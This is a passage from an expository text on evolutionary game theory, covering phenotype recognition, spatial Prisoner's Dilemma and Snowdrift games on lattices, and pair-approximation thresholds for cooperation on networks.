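For general payoffs, with individuals of different phenotypes always defecting against each other, cooperators are more common under the same favourable conditions if

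(1 + √3)(R − P) > T − S.

In a large well-mixed population without phenotypes, the factor 1 + √3, about 2.73, becomes 1. Nowak and colleagues call this factor the structure coefficient, and it measures how heavily payoffs between like strategies count relative to those between unlike ones.

The three games from the first section all meet this condition. For the Prisoner's Dilemma (3, 0, 5, 1), the two sides of the condition are 5.46 and 5, so it holds only narrowly. For Snowdrift (3, 1, 5, 0), they are 8.2 and 4. Without phenotypes they would be 3 and 4, and Snowdrift would fail the condition, which agrees with its stable mixture of one third cooperators. The Stag Hunt (5, 0, 3, 1) meets the condition with or without phenotypes. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the most likely to fail, because it needs a factor of 2.5 and the factor falls to about 2.05 with only one phenotype mutant per generation.

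### Mutation that helps and mutation that harms

When phenotypes rarely change, almost everyone has the same one, so cooperators help almost everybody and the threshold grows in proportion to 1/ν. When phenotypes mutate more often, a shared phenotype is better evidence of recent common ancestry.

How much better depends on the space in which phenotypes vary. On a line, a step up followed by a step down leads back to the starting point. Such returns are less common when a phenotype consists of several independent traits. In the extreme case, every mutation creates a phenotype that has never existed before. Two individuals can then share a phenotype only if neither lineage has mutated since their common ancestor, a condition geneticists call identity by descent. As phenotypes mutate faster, the common ancestor of a matching pair becomes more recent, and the threshold falls towards 1.

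The table shows the threshold for this case, for the line, and for a ring of ten phenotypes. The first column is the average number of phenotype changes along one lineage in the time two random lineages take to coalesce. In the Wright–Fisher process, this is also the number of phenotype mutants per generation. The values follow from the published formulas for rare strategy mutation.

| Phenotype changes | Unbounded line | Ring of ten phenotypes | Every mutation new |
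|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 8.3 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 13.8 | 1.005 |

Strategy mutation has the opposite effect, because it makes individuals with the same phenotype less likely to share a strategy. On a line with very frequent phenotype mutation, the threshold is 2.9 if one offspring per generation draws a random strategy, 4.4 if five do, and 11 if fifty do. New defectors also keep appearing inside clusters of cooperators, where they receive help without giving any.

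Antal and colleagues consider the favourable combination plausible because strategy might depend on a few genes and phenotype on many, and because people may find it easier to change their appearance than their behaviour. The cultural case also assumes that people copy both traits from the same person, as offspring in the model inherit both from one parent. If people copied one person's appearance and another's behaviour, the link between the two would weaken even without mutation.

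### When phenotypes run out

The ring in the table comes from *Phenotypic Assortment and the Evolution of Cooperation in Finite Periodic Phenotype Spaces* (Kroumi, 2026). It represents a trait whose values wrap around, such as seasonal timing. With several such traits, the space is a torus. Many recognition cues have a limited number of forms, so a finite space is often more realistic than an endless line.

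When phenotypes rarely change, the ring and the line have the same threshold, because lineages seldom go all the way around the ring. When phenotypes change often, lineages pass through every phenotype many times, and any two individuals have about a one in ten chance of sharing a phenotype, regardless of ancestry. At 100 changes per lineage, the common ancestor of two matching individuals lived about 0.93N generations ago, only slightly more recently than the common ancestor of a random pair. The threshold for this ring is lowest, about 2.5, at three or four changes per lineage.

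Kroumi proves that the threshold goes to infinity at both extremes for any ring or torus, so there is always a best rate in between. Nowak and colleagues describe a similar optimum in a model where people belong to social groups and copy both the strategies and the memberships of successful individuals. If people rarely try new groups, everyone ends up in the same ones. If they try new groups constantly, memberships don't last long enough to become associated with a strategy. In both cases the population is effectively well-mixed.

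Faster phenotype mutation always helps cooperation on an infinite line of phenotypes, but here, on a ring, it can hurt. This effect depends on the number of phenotypes, so mutation could be faster on a larger ring before it hurt cooperation.

### Blurred recognition

Kroumi (2026), in *The evolution of cooperation under imperfect phenotypic recognition*, again uses the unbounded space but lets cooperators make mistakes. A cooperator helps an individual at phenotypic distance d with probability e^(−αd), where α is the sharpness of recognition. With α = 1, it helps 37% of individuals one step away and 14% of those two steps away. With α = 0.1, it helps 90% and 82%.

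Kroumi proves that the threshold always falls as recognition becomes sharper and is lowest with exact matching. More generous cooperators also receive more help, but individuals at a greater distance tend to have older common ancestors, so help given to them is more likely to reach defectors. For rare strategy mutation and one phenotype change per lineage, Kroumi's formula gives a threshold of 2.9 with exact matching, 4.5 with α = 1 and 28 with α = 0.1.

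The loss shrinks when phenotypes change often. At 100 changes per lineage the three thresholds are 2.2, 2.4 and 4.9, and all three approach 1 + 2/√3 as the number of changes grows without bound, because the population is then spread over so many phenotypes that matching that is imprecise by a few steps makes little difference. With two or more dimensions, the threshold approaches 1 in this limit for any α and any fixed strategy mutation rate. The approach is slow in two dimensions, where the threshold is still about 1.2 at 100 changes even with exact matching and rare strategy mutation.

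Cooperators in this model sometimes mistakenly help individuals with a different phenotype, but they never refuse to help one with their own. The proof covers only help that declines exponentially with distance. Kroumi uses the same rule on the torus, where sharper recognition and more dimensions also lower the threshold.

Kroumi derives both sets of results analytically and doesn't simulate either model, but the formulas agree with earlier work where the two overlap. For frequent phenotype mutation on a line and the strategy mutation rate that Antal and colleagues simulated, the formula for blurred recognition also gives 2.57.

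### Showing fewer phenotypes

In these models everyone displays exactly one phenotype. Wu, Fu and Wang (2018), in *Phenotype affinity mediated interactions can facilitate the evolution of cooperation*, let individuals display several at once from a set of possible phenotypes that everyone carries. Each displayed phenotype reduces an individual's payoff by θ. The more displayed phenotypes two individuals have in common, the more likely they are to play the Prisoner's Dilemma with each other. Defectors therefore gain access to cooperators by displaying more phenotypes, and cooperators can avoid defectors by displaying fewer.

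When θ is very small, defectors are more common, especially those who display many phenotypes. At θ = 0.1 the two strategies are about equally common, and at higher values cooperators are more common. The most successful cooperators display very few phenotypes. As a result they seldom interact even with each other, but their encounters with defectors fall by more than their encounters with each other.

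Common ancestry plays a different role in the model of Wu and colleagues than in that of Antal and colleagues. Wu and colleagues use the rare-mutant limit, and a mutation redraws the strategy and the displayed phenotypes together, so a cooperator can appear with a new combination of phenotypes in a single step, as in the tag model of Traulsen and Nowak. When strategy and phenotype mutate separately, a cooperative family has to drift away from the defectors in phenotype one step at a time, and its success depends on how long its members keep their ancestor's strategy.

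## Clusters on a lattice in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game

On a lattice, cooperators tend to help relatives because relatives occupy neighboring sites, whereas in the phenotype models they do so because relatives look alike. Martin Nowak and Robert May made the spatial mechanism famous in 1992 with *Evolutionary games and spatial chaos*. In its simulations of a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperators survived without signals, tags or memory.

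### Borders and corners

*Evolutionary games and spatial periodicity* (2022) describes a model in which each site of a square grid holds one player. Each player plays against its eight immediate neighbours and itself. A cooperator scores 1 against a cooperator, a defector scores T against a cooperator, and either scores 0 against a defector. All players then switch at once to the strategy of the highest scorer in their neighbourhood, unless their own score is the highest.

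Since S and P are both zero, a player facing a defector gets the same payoff from cooperating as from defecting, so the game is on the boundary between the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift. With independent partners the payoff gap is −(T − 1)x, so cooperators still die out whenever T is above 1. In *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) repeated the simulation for T between 1 and 2 without the games against oneself, and cooperators persisted over much of that range.

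A straight border between cooperators and defectors explains most of this. A cooperator on the border has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5, while the defector opposite has three and earns 3T. If T is below 5/3, the cooperator earns more than any defector nearby, so the defector switches and the whole border moves toward the defectors. If players also play against themselves, the border cooperator earns 6 and the limit rises to 2.

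Defectors do invade, but they can stop spreading. Suppose T is 1.5 and a single defector appears among cooperators. It earns 12, so all eight neighbours copy it. The four corners of this block of nine now have five cooperating neighbours each and earn 7.5. Every cooperator next to the block has a cooperating neighbour further out that earns 8, so nobody else switches. The block can grow only if 5T is more than 8, so T must be above 1.6.

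All payoffs here are whole numbers or whole multiples of T, so the outcome can change only at values of T where two payoffs are equal. The replicator equation contains none of these thresholds. At T = 1.4, a defector with five cooperating neighbours has the same payoff as a cooperator with seven, and Roca and colleagues found an isolated irregularity at that value.

### Snowdrift on the same lattice

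In 2004, Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported in *Nature* that spatial structure often hinders cooperation in the Snowdrift game, even though it can rescue cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperation is harder to sustain.

In their Snowdrift game, clearing the road is worth b to each driver and takes work worth c, which two cooperators share. The payoffs are R = b − c/2, S = b − c, T = b and P = 0. Dividing (R, S, T, P) by R gives (1, 1 − κ, 1 + κ, 0), where κ = c/(2b − c), so the game is described by κ alone, which lies between 0 and 1. With independent partners, the share of cooperators settles at 1 − κ. The Snowdrift game from the first section, (3, 1, 5, 0), has κ = 2/3.

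Doebeli and Hauert (2005) report in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* that space raises cooperation when κ is very small, lowers it at moderate values and eliminates it at high ones. Fu, Nowak and Hauert (2010), in *Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations*, studied a lattice where each player has eight neighbours. When κ was below 0.1, nearly everyone cooperated. Between 0.1 and about 0.78, there were fewer cooperators than the replicator equation predicts, often by more than ten percentage points. Above 0.78 cooperators died out, although the equation predicts that they make up up to 22% of the population.

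Over most of the range in the Snowdrift game, the assumption of independence correctly predicts a lasting mixture of cooperators and defectors but overestimates the share of cooperators. Near the upper end, it still predicts a mixture, although cooperators die out. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it errs in the other direction, predicting extinction where cooperators survive.

### How cooperators invade

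Fu and colleagues investigated why the two games differ by filling a lattice with defectors, placing a small square of cooperators in the middle and watching it grow or disappear. At each step, a random player compares its total payoff with that of a random neighbour. If the neighbour earned more, the player copies the neighbour's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference.

In Snowdrift, a single cooperator can match its defecting neighbours. It earns 8(1 − κ) from the eight of them, and each of them earns 1 + κ from it, so it does at least as well as they do if κ is no more than 7/9, or about 0.78. Cooperators died out at this threshold in the simulation, whatever the size of the starting square.

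A lone cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma always earns less than its neighbours, so cooperators can only invade as a group. In the donation game that Fu and colleagues used, a lone cooperator loses 8c and receives nothing. Cooperators never invaded when the cost-to-benefit ratio c/b was above about 0.15. Just below that value, a cluster needed about 60 cooperators to survive.

In both games, successful invasions had two phases. First the cooperators near the starting square rearranged themselves while their number hardly grew. Then they spread outwards at a steady speed, so their number grew with the square of time.

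In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperators broke up into compact patches as c/b rose. In the Snowdrift game, they formed thin, branching clusters, and near the extinction threshold they were mostly alone or in pairs.

The payoffs explain this result. In Snowdrift with κ = 2/3, a defector with five cooperating neighbours earns 8.3, while a cooperator surrounded by cooperators earns 8. Defectors can therefore enter a patch of cooperators through any indentation in its edge. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with b = 1 and c = 0.14, a cooperator surrounded by cooperators earns 6.9, and a defector earns more only if it has at least seven cooperating neighbours.

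Compact patches in the Prisoner's Dilemma are not safe either. With the same values, a cooperator on a straight border earns 3.9 and the defector opposite earns 3, so cooperators advance. But they advance one at a time, and the first has only three cooperating neighbours and earns 1.9. The defectors on either side of it now have four and earn 4. EvoLudo, the online tutorial that accompanies the 2004 paper, describes the resulting cycle, in which cooperators expand, the border becomes ragged, defectors push in, and patches split off. Some of these patches grow and divide, and others shrink and vanish.

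### Measuring the shape of a cluster

Fu and colleagues measured cluster shape by counting links. For each cluster, let I be the number of links between its members and O the number of links to defectors outside. The measure is

γ = (2I − O)/(2I + O).

In γ, each link inside a cluster counts twice because both ends are cooperators. A lone cooperator has γ = −1. A long straight line of cooperators, each with two cooperating neighbours out of eight, has a γ close to −0.5. A three-by-three block has 20 inside links and 32 outside links, so its γ is 0.11, and a ten-by-ten block has a γ of 0.71. The value for the whole lattice is the average over clusters, weighted by their size.

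In the Prisoner's Dilemma, γ was always above 0.5, so cooperators had at least three times as many cooperating neighbours as defecting ones. In the Snowdrift game, γ fell below zero at κ ≈ 0.32, and beyond that point cooperators had more defecting neighbours than cooperating ones. Fu and colleagues call the first pattern positive assortment and the second negative assortment.

They use "assortment" differently from the earlier sections, where it means p_C − p_D, the difference between cooperators' and defectors' chances of meeting a cooperator. Their measure, γ, is roughly 2p_C − 1, the share of a cooperator's neighbours that cooperate minus the share that defect, and it doesn't adjust for how common cooperators are. In a well-mixed Snowdrift population with one third cooperators, γ would be −1/3 although p_C − p_D is zero. A negative γ at high κ therefore doesn't show that cooperators avoid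 each other.

The crossing point at κ = 0.32 is better evidence. Half of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate there, while cooperators make up 68% of a well-mixed population. If spatial structure lowered that share to 58%, for example, 69% of the average defector's neighbours would cooperate, and assortment would be −0.19. The snapshots fit this, since at low κ they show isolated specks of defectors inside a large cooperating region.

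For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two definitions give the same sign, and assortment is very strong. Suppose cooperators make up 10% of the lattice close to the extinction threshold. With γ above 0.5, p_C is above 0.75 and p_D is below 0.03, so assortment is at least 0.72. Under the condition b(p_C − p_D) > c from the first section, cooperators should spread whenever c/b is below 0.72, but they die out at c/b = 0.15.

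The condition fails because it compares the average cooperator with the average defector. Most defectors on this lattice never meet a cooperator, so they earn nothing and don't compete with cooperators. The defectors who do compete live along the edges of the patches and earn far more than the average defector. Doebeli and Hauert describe the same problem in terms of kinship. When offspring stay close to their parents, relatives help each other but also compete for the same sites. Some early models suggested that these two effects cancel exactly, but in lattice models like this one they don't cancel completely.

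### When crowding helps

Roca and colleagues explain the difference between the games through the local share of cooperators, the share among a player's own neighbours. They argue that on a lattice this share tends to be higher than the share in the whole population. In Snowdrift, cooperators and defectors are in balance when the local share reaches the equilibrium value for a well-mixed population, so the overall share ends up below that value. In the Stag Hunt, the local share can pass the threshold for cooperation even when the overall share doesn't, and cooperation then spreads from there.

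This can't be true of every player, because when everyone has the same number of neighbours, the local share averaged over all players equals the overall share. But it can be true of players along the edges of clusters, where cooperators and defectors compete.

The outcome there depends on how much each type gains from one more cooperating neighbour, which is R − S for a cooperator and T − P for a defector.

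| Game | Cooperator's gain | Defector's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt (5, 0, 3, 1) | 5 | 2 |
| Donation game | b | b |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (3, 0, 5, 1) | 3 | 4 |
| Snowdrift (3, 1, 5, 0) | 2 | 5 |

If clustering raises the share of cooperating neighbours equally for competing cooperators and defectors, it helps cooperators in the Stag Hunt, makes no difference in the donation game and hurts cooperators in Snowdrift. In the donation game, cooperators need more cooperating neighbours than the defectors they compete with.

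### Other rules and neighbourhoods

Doebeli and Hauert report that the Snowdrift result holds for other neighbourhood sizes and update rules, and EvoLudo calls the contrast between the two games "very robust". *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (2026) still describes the inhibition of cooperation in spatial Snowdrift as a known result. The systematic comparison by Roca and colleagues limits the claimed contrast for both games.

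They set R = 1 and P = 0 and ran each game on lattices of 10,000 players, half of whom started as cooperators. For each type of game, they averaged the final share of cooperators over a square of payoffs. The square covered S from −1 to 0 and T from 0 to 1 in the Stag Hunt, S from −1 to 0 and T from 1 to 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and S from 0 to 1 and T from 1 to 2 in Snowdrift. The table gives the results for eight neighbours, with all players updating at once.

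| How players choose a new strategy | Stag Hunt | Snowdrift | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed population | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Compare with one random neighbour, copy if better, in proportion to the difference | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| The same, but compare with all neighbours | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Pick from the neighbourhood in proportion to payoff | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.0005 |
| Copy the best neighbour | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.20 |

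The Stag Hunt is the only game in which space clearly raised cooperation under every rule in the table. In Snowdrift, space lowered cooperation under the two proportional rules, which resemble those of Hauert and Doebeli, and raised it when players copied the best neighbour. Killingback and Doebeli also found a rise with this copying rule in 1996, so the two reports are consistent once one accounts for the different rules. In another study, where players chose the best reply to their neighbours, space helped cooperators at the temptations where Hauert and Doebeli had found that it harmed them, and vice versa.

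In the Prisoner's Dilemma, copying the best neighbour was the only rule that made much difference on average. This is consistent with Fu and colleagues' finding that cooperators survive when c/b is below 0.15. That limit corresponds to T = 1.18 and S = −0.18 on Roca and colleagues' scale, and the corner of the square within it covers only about 3% of the square's area. Cooperators survive under the proportional rules, but only where the dilemma is mild.

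The border calculation explains why copying the best neighbour favours cooperation so strongly. A straight border of cooperators advances if 5R + 3S > 3T + 5P, which on this scale means T − S < 5/3. This condition holds in 22% of the Prisoner's Dilemma square and 94% of the Stag Hunt square, close to the simulated averages of 20% and 95%.

Copying the best also protects cooperators who are losing. In a three-by-three block of cooperators among defectors, with the payoffs (3, 0, 5, 1), the cooperator in the middle of each side earns 15 and the defector next to it earns 20. But that cooperator also sees the one in the centre, who earns 24, and copies it instead, so the block never changes. Under the proportional rules, the side cooperator would sometimes switch to defection. No defector around the intact block would copy a cooperator, because each earns more than any cooperator next to it,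 so the block would begin to shrink.

Roca and colleagues also show that it matters whether a player's neighbours are neighbours of each other. On a lattice with eight neighbours per player, three-sevenths of the possible pairs are, and with four neighbours none are. Under the one-neighbour rule, the Stag Hunt average was 0.83 on the eight-neighbour lattice and 0.56 on a random network where everyone also had eight neighbours. With four neighbours, the lattice and the random network gave similar results, 0.68 and 0.62. When neighbours are linked to each other, a new cooperator is connected both to the player it copied and to some of that player's cooperating neighbours.

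The order of updating, in contrast, rarely mattered. In 1993 Huberman and Glance had found that cooperation vanished from one of Nowak and May's games when players updated one at a time. Roca and colleagues confirmed that timing can matter, mostly when players copy their best neighbour in a small region of Snowdrift games with a high temptation and a low S. Timing has a larger effect if individuals inherit a probability of cooperating instead of always cooperating or always defecting. In that case, Hauert (2004) reports in *Cooperation in structured populations*, space raises cooperation in Snowdrift when players update one at a time and lowers it when they all update together.

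The strength of selection also matters. Roca and colleagues used the same pairwise comparison formula as Traulsen and Nowak, in which players sometimes copy a neighbour who earned less. The average for the Stag Hunt was 0.75 under strong selection (β = 10) and 0.48 under weak selection (β = 0.1), slightly below the well-mixed value. Snowdrift stayed at 0.42 at both strengths. Under weak selection, copying is nearly random, so successful clusters gain little advantage.

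In a 2002 comparison, Hauert concluded that the benefit of space in the Prisoner's Dilemma was almost independent of the update rule. Roca and colleagues attribute this conclusion to his simulations stopping after 48 steps, when lattices of that size need well over 1,000 to settle.

Fu and colleagues suggest that biologists could use cluster shape to tell which game microbes are playing, since compact patches point to a Prisoner's Dilemma and threads to Snowdrift. They checked this with two update rules, both based on comparing a player's payoff with that of one random neighbour. Other rules change the outcome considerably, so a biologist would also need to know how the microbes replace each other.

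### Mistakes that run in families

In all these lattice models, offspring inherit a strategy exactly. In *A Mutation Threshold for Cooperative Takeover*, Champagne-Ruel and Charbonneau (2022) also let players inherit how often they make mistakes. They were interested in the origin of life, when early molecules may have cooperated in noisy conditions.

Their lattice has 128 by 128 players, each of which always cooperates, always defects or plays tit-for-tat. Each plays 2,000 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs (3, 0, 5, 1), against each of its eight neighbours and then copies the strategy of the highest scorer around it. At every move, a player has a small probability, its error rate, of doing the opposite of what it intended.

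Mistakes are especially bad for tit-for-tat. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns defecting and earn 2.5 per round instead of 3, and another mistake can lead them into constant mutual defection. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, about a third of games between two such players contain at least one mistake. When error rates were fixed for each site, unconditional cooperators came to dominate at the lowest error rates and defectors at the highest.

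Champagne-Ruel and Charbonneau then let players who copied a strategy also copy its error rate, and let that rate mutate with probability μ. With a typical starting error rate of 1 in 10,000, tit-for-tat's share grew with μ until it filled the lattice at about μ = 0.01. Smaller mutations required a higher μ for this to happen. Tit-for-tat stayed dominant up to about μ = 0.8, where cooperation broke down. Each result is an average over 20 runs.

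The takeover happened because tit-for-tat players who made few mistakes scored higher and passed on both their strategy and their low error rate. As μ rose, the average error rate of tit-for-tat fell sharply, while that of the other two strategies hardly changed. The signalling models also show linkage, but here it is between a strategy and its accuracy. A description that tracked the three strategies and a single average error rate would not capture this linkage.

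Mutation helps here partly because it changes only the error rate and never turns a cooperator into a defector, whereas strategy mutations in the tag and phenotype models keep bringing defectors back. The finding that mutation favours cooperation above a threshold therefore applies to mutation in traits that make cooperation work better, not to mutation in general.

The takeover also needed the lattice, because tit-for-tat no longer took over when Champagne-Ruel and Charbonneau drew each player's neighbours at random from the whole population. But independence doesn't necessarily predict the collapse of cooperation in this game. Over 2,000 rounds without mistakes, two tit-for-tat players earn 6,000 each, and a defector who meets one earns 2,004. The repeated game between these two strategies is a Stag Hunt, and tit-for-tat needs only about 0.025% of a well-mixed population to spread.

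## Tracking pairs of neighbours on a network

In the lattice simulations, the average cooperator did much better than the average defector, yet cooperators often died out because the few defectors they competed with did better still. A theory of cooperation on networks therefore has to predict both how alike neighbours are and who competes with whom. When selection is weak, pair approximation lets us work out both by hand. In *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006) used it to derive the rule that, on a network where everyone has k neighbours, selection can favour cooperation if b/c > k.

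Each of N individuals occupies one site of the network and plays the donation game with all its neighbours. A cooperator with i cooperating neighbours earns bi − kc, and a defector with i cooperating neighbours earns bi. Fitness is 1 − w + w × payoff, where w is small.

### How alike neighbours become

Let q(C|C) be the chance that a cooperator's neighbour cooperates and q(C|D) the chance that a defector's neighbour does. These are the p_C and p_D of the first section, applied to neighbours. Given x, the share of cooperators, we can calculate either chance from the other, so x and q(C|C) describe the whole population in this approximation.

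Under the death-birth rule, a random individual dies and its neighbours compete to fill the vacant site, each with a chance proportional to its fitness. If payoffs had no effect, cooperators would replace defectors as often as defectors replaced cooperators, since both events start from a link between the two types, and the average change in x would be zero. Payoffs shift this average away from zero only in proportion to w.

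The number of links between two cooperators is different, because it changes even without selection. Suppose a defector dies and a cooperating neighbour's offspring takes the site. The new cooperator has its parent next to it, and each of its other k − 1 neighbours cooperates with probability q(C|D), because until now they were a defector's neighbours. On average the network gains 1 + (k − 1)q(C|D) links between cooperators. When a defector's offspring replaces a cooperator, the network loses (k − 1)q(C|C) of them. The two events are equally frequent, so the number of links is steady only if

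q(C|C) − q(C|D) = 1/(k − 1).

To close the equations, pair approximation assumes that the strategies of the dead individual's k − 1 neighbours other than the parent depend on the dead individual's strategy and, once that is known, are independent of the parent's strategy.

When each individual has four neighbours, the proportion of cooperators among a cooperator's neighbours is 1/3 higher in absolute terms than among a defector's. If 10% of the population cooperates, 40% of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate but only 7% of a defector's do. Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco (2007), in *Breaking the symmetry between interaction and replacement in evolutionary dynamics on graphs*, interpret this result in terms of ancestry. If each individual has k neighbours, two neighbours share a recent ancestor with probability 1/(k − 1), and otherwise the neighbour is like a random member of the population.

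This correlation forms quickly. With four neighbours, any departure of the difference from 1/3 shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 in each generation of N replacements. Selection is far slower. With w = 0.01, b = 5 and c = 1, it raises the share of cooperators from 50% by less than 0.2 percentage points in a generation. We can therefore treat the difference as fixed at 1/(k − 1) while x changes slowly.

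### Competing for a vacant site

Consider a cooperator and a defector that are both next to a vacant site. The individual that died gave the same to both, so only their other k − 1 neighbours can make a difference to what they receive. The cooperator earns b(k − 1)q(C|C) − kc from the game and the defector earns b(k − 1)q(C|D). Since the two probabilities differ by 1/(k − 1), the cooperator has exactly one more cooperating neighbour on average, and its payoff exceeds the defector's by

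b − kc.

Cooperators gain if b/c > k. The full calculation gives, per generation,

dx/dt = w × (k − 2)/(k − 1) × x(1 − x)(b − kc),

which has the form of the replicator equation for the donation game, with b − kc in place of −c. The sign doesn't depend on x, so the same threshold applies throughout the spread of cooperation. For k = 2, where the factor k − 2 makes the equation useless, Ohtsuki and colleagues did a separate exact calculation for a ring and found the same rule.

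The assortment condition from the first section gives a different threshold. Counting all k neighbours, the average cooperator has k/(k − 1) more cooperating neighbours than the average defector, so the condition would be b/c > k − 1, or a threshold of 3 instead of 4 when each individual has four neighbours. As on the lattice, this condition compares individuals that don't compete with each other. Two competitors for the same site both have that site as a neighbour, which removes part of the cooperator's advantage.

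For general payoffs, a single cooperator is more likely to take over than a single defector if (k + 1)(R − P) > (k − 1)(T − S). The Prisoner's Dilemma with (R, S, T, P) = (3, 0, 5, 1) meets this condition only when each individual has k = 2 neighbours.

### Competing with a neighbour

Now suppose individuals update by pairwise comparison, as in the tag model, but compare themselves only with neighbours. Without selection, a randomly chosen individual copies a random neighbour with probability 1/2. This is the death-birth process at half speed, so the correlation between neighbours is again 1/(k − 1).

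The competitors are now a cooperator and a defector next to each other. The cooperator receives b(k − 1)q(C|C) from its other neighbours and nothing from the defector. The defector receives b(k − 1)q(C|D) from its other neighbours and b from the cooperator. The cooperator still has one more cooperating neighbour among the others, but the defector has the cooperator itself. The benefits cancel, and the payoff gap is

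−kc.

Selection therefore never favours cooperation, however large the benefit, although neighbours are exactly as alike as under the death-birth rule.

Morita (2008), in *Extended Pair Approximation of Evolutionary Game on Complex Networks*, found the same for birth-death updating, where an individual reproduces with probability proportional to its fitness and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. Morita also let neighbours swap places, which weakens the correlation. When each individual has four neighbours and a fifth of all steps are swaps, the correlation falls from 0.33 to 0.22. Cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma then do even worse, because they keep helping the defector they compete with while receiving less help from others.

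The update rule matters just as much in Snowdrift. With payoffs (3, 1, 5, 0), a well-mixed population settles at one third cooperators. On a network where each player has four neighbours, pair approximation gives 70% cooperators under the death-birth rule and 17% under birth-death or pairwise comparison. To tell whether the network helps or harms cooperation, a modeller therefore needs to know the update rule as well as the game and the exact correlation between neighbours.

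Morita's formula can also be checked against the lattice simulations by Fu and colleagues, who used pairwise comparison. For their Snowdrift game with eight neighbours, pair approximation puts the share of cooperators above its well-mixed value when the cost parameter κ is below 0.5 and below it when κ is above 0.5, with extinction above 0.875. In the simulations, the share fell below the well-mixed value from about κ = 0.1, and cooperators died out at 0.78. The approximation therefore correctly predicts that the lattice reduces cooperation at high κ, but wrongly predicts that it increases cooperation between 0.1 and 0.5. The derivation does not account for the strong selection in those simulations or for the many neighbours on the lattice that were also neighbours of each other.

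### Rules in between

*Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* studies networks on which, without selection, everybody is equally likely to be replaced. Each update has two steps, a birth and a death, in either order, and the paper sorts update rules by which step payoffs affect. The second step takes place among the neighbours of one site, which are two steps apart on the network. If payoffs affect this step, cooperation can succeed, whether they determine who fills a vacancy or which neighbour an offspring displaces. If payoffs affect only the first step, the network has no effect on which strategy weak selection favours.

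Several other rules mix the two kinds of competition, and the threshold then follows from averaging the two payoff gaps. Under imitation updating, an individual either keeps its own strategy or adopts that of a neighbour, with probabilities proportional to fitness. It competes with its neighbours, and they compete with each other. Weighted by how often the competitors differ in strategy, these contests count in the ratio 2 to k. The average gap is then proportional to

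2(−kc) + k(b − kc) = k[b − (k + 2)c],

which reproduces the condition b/c > k + 2 that Ohtsuki and colleagues derived for this rule.

*Evolution of cooperation under a generalized death-birth process* (2023) varies the weight individuals give their own strategy when choosing which to adopt. The threshold for cooperation rises with this weight, and in a finite population it becomes infinite once the weight reaches 1 − 2k/N. For N = 36 individuals with k = 4 neighbours each, this happens at a weight of 7/9. Individuals then compete mostly with their immediate neighbours, and no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation.

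Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, find this sensitivity troubling. Real populations don't follow a strict sequence of one birth and then one death, which modellers adopt only for convenience. They propose a mixed rule in which a share s of updates is death-birth and the rest are birth-death. The average gap is then sb − kc, so the threshold for b/c is k/s, or 2k with equal shares. The threshold is k when all updates are death-birth and rises as s falls, but cooperation is ruled out entirely only when all updates are birth-death.

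Competition can also follow a different network from the game. Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco gave each individual h partners to play with and g neighbours whose offspring could replace it, with l individuals in both groups. Resemblance builds up only along the links of replacement, so only the l shared links bring a cooperator extra help. A cooperator competing for a site has on average l/g more cooperating partners than a defector, which gives

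b/c > hg/l.

If the interaction and replacement networks are the same, the condition b/c > hg/l reduces to b/c > k, where k is the number of neighbours. With h = 6 interaction neighbours, g = 8 replacement neighbours and l = 4 neighbours common to both networks, the threshold is 12. If nobody plays with the individuals who might replace them (l = 0), cooperation is never favoured, even though relatives still live next to each other.

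### Exact thresholds in finite populations

Pair approximation assumes an infinite population. Ohtsuki and colleagues tested its rule in finite ones by placing one cooperator among 99 or 499 defectors and counting how often its descendants took over, in a million runs for each setting. Selection was weak (w = 0.01), and the average number of neighbours, k, ranged from 2 to 10. On rings, lattices and random networks, cooperators began to do better than a neutral mutant when the benefit was slightly above the predicted threshold of k times the cost. The gap was smaller with 500 individuals than with 100, and it was largest when individuals had ten neighbours on average but the number varied from one individual to another.

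An exact calculation explains the discrepancy. Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, trace ancestry backwards, as Antal and colleagues did for phenotypes. On a network, a lineage moves from an individual to its parent at a neighbouring site, so it takes a random walk. Let t_n be the average time that two lineages take to meet when they start at the two ends of a random walk of n steps. Without selection, t_n is also the average time that the individuals at those two ends have different strategies before one strategy takes over.

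Under the death-birth rule, a cooperator competes with individuals two steps away. The cooperator always gives up c and its competitor does so except during a time t₂, so the cooperator's additional loss is ct₂. The cooperator's neighbour helps it except during a time t₁. The competitor's neighbour is three steps from the cooperator and helps except during t₃. The cooperator's additional benefit is therefore b(t₃ − t₁), and selection favours cooperation if

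b(t₃ − t₁) > ct₂.

On a network where everyone has k neighbours, these times have a simple form. Two lineages that start from the same site and separate take N steps on average to meet again. Each additional step between the starting points subtracts 1 from the meeting time and adds N multiplied by the chance that the walk had just returned to its start. A walk of no steps is always at its start, a walk of one step never is, and a walk of two steps is there with probability 1/k. This gives t₁ = N − 1, t₂ = N − 2 and t₃ = N + N/k − 3, the values that *Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks* (2022) also lists. The threshold is

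b/c > (N − 2)/(N/k − 2).

For 100 individuals with four neighbours each, the times are 99, 98 and 122. The condition is 23b > 98c, so the benefit must exceed 4.26 times the cost. Under pair approximation, a benefit of 4.1 times the cost would be enough, but selection opposes cooperation in this population.

| Neighbours | Pair approximation | 100 individuals | 500 individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.04 | 2.01 |
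| 4 | 4 | 4.26 | 4.05 |
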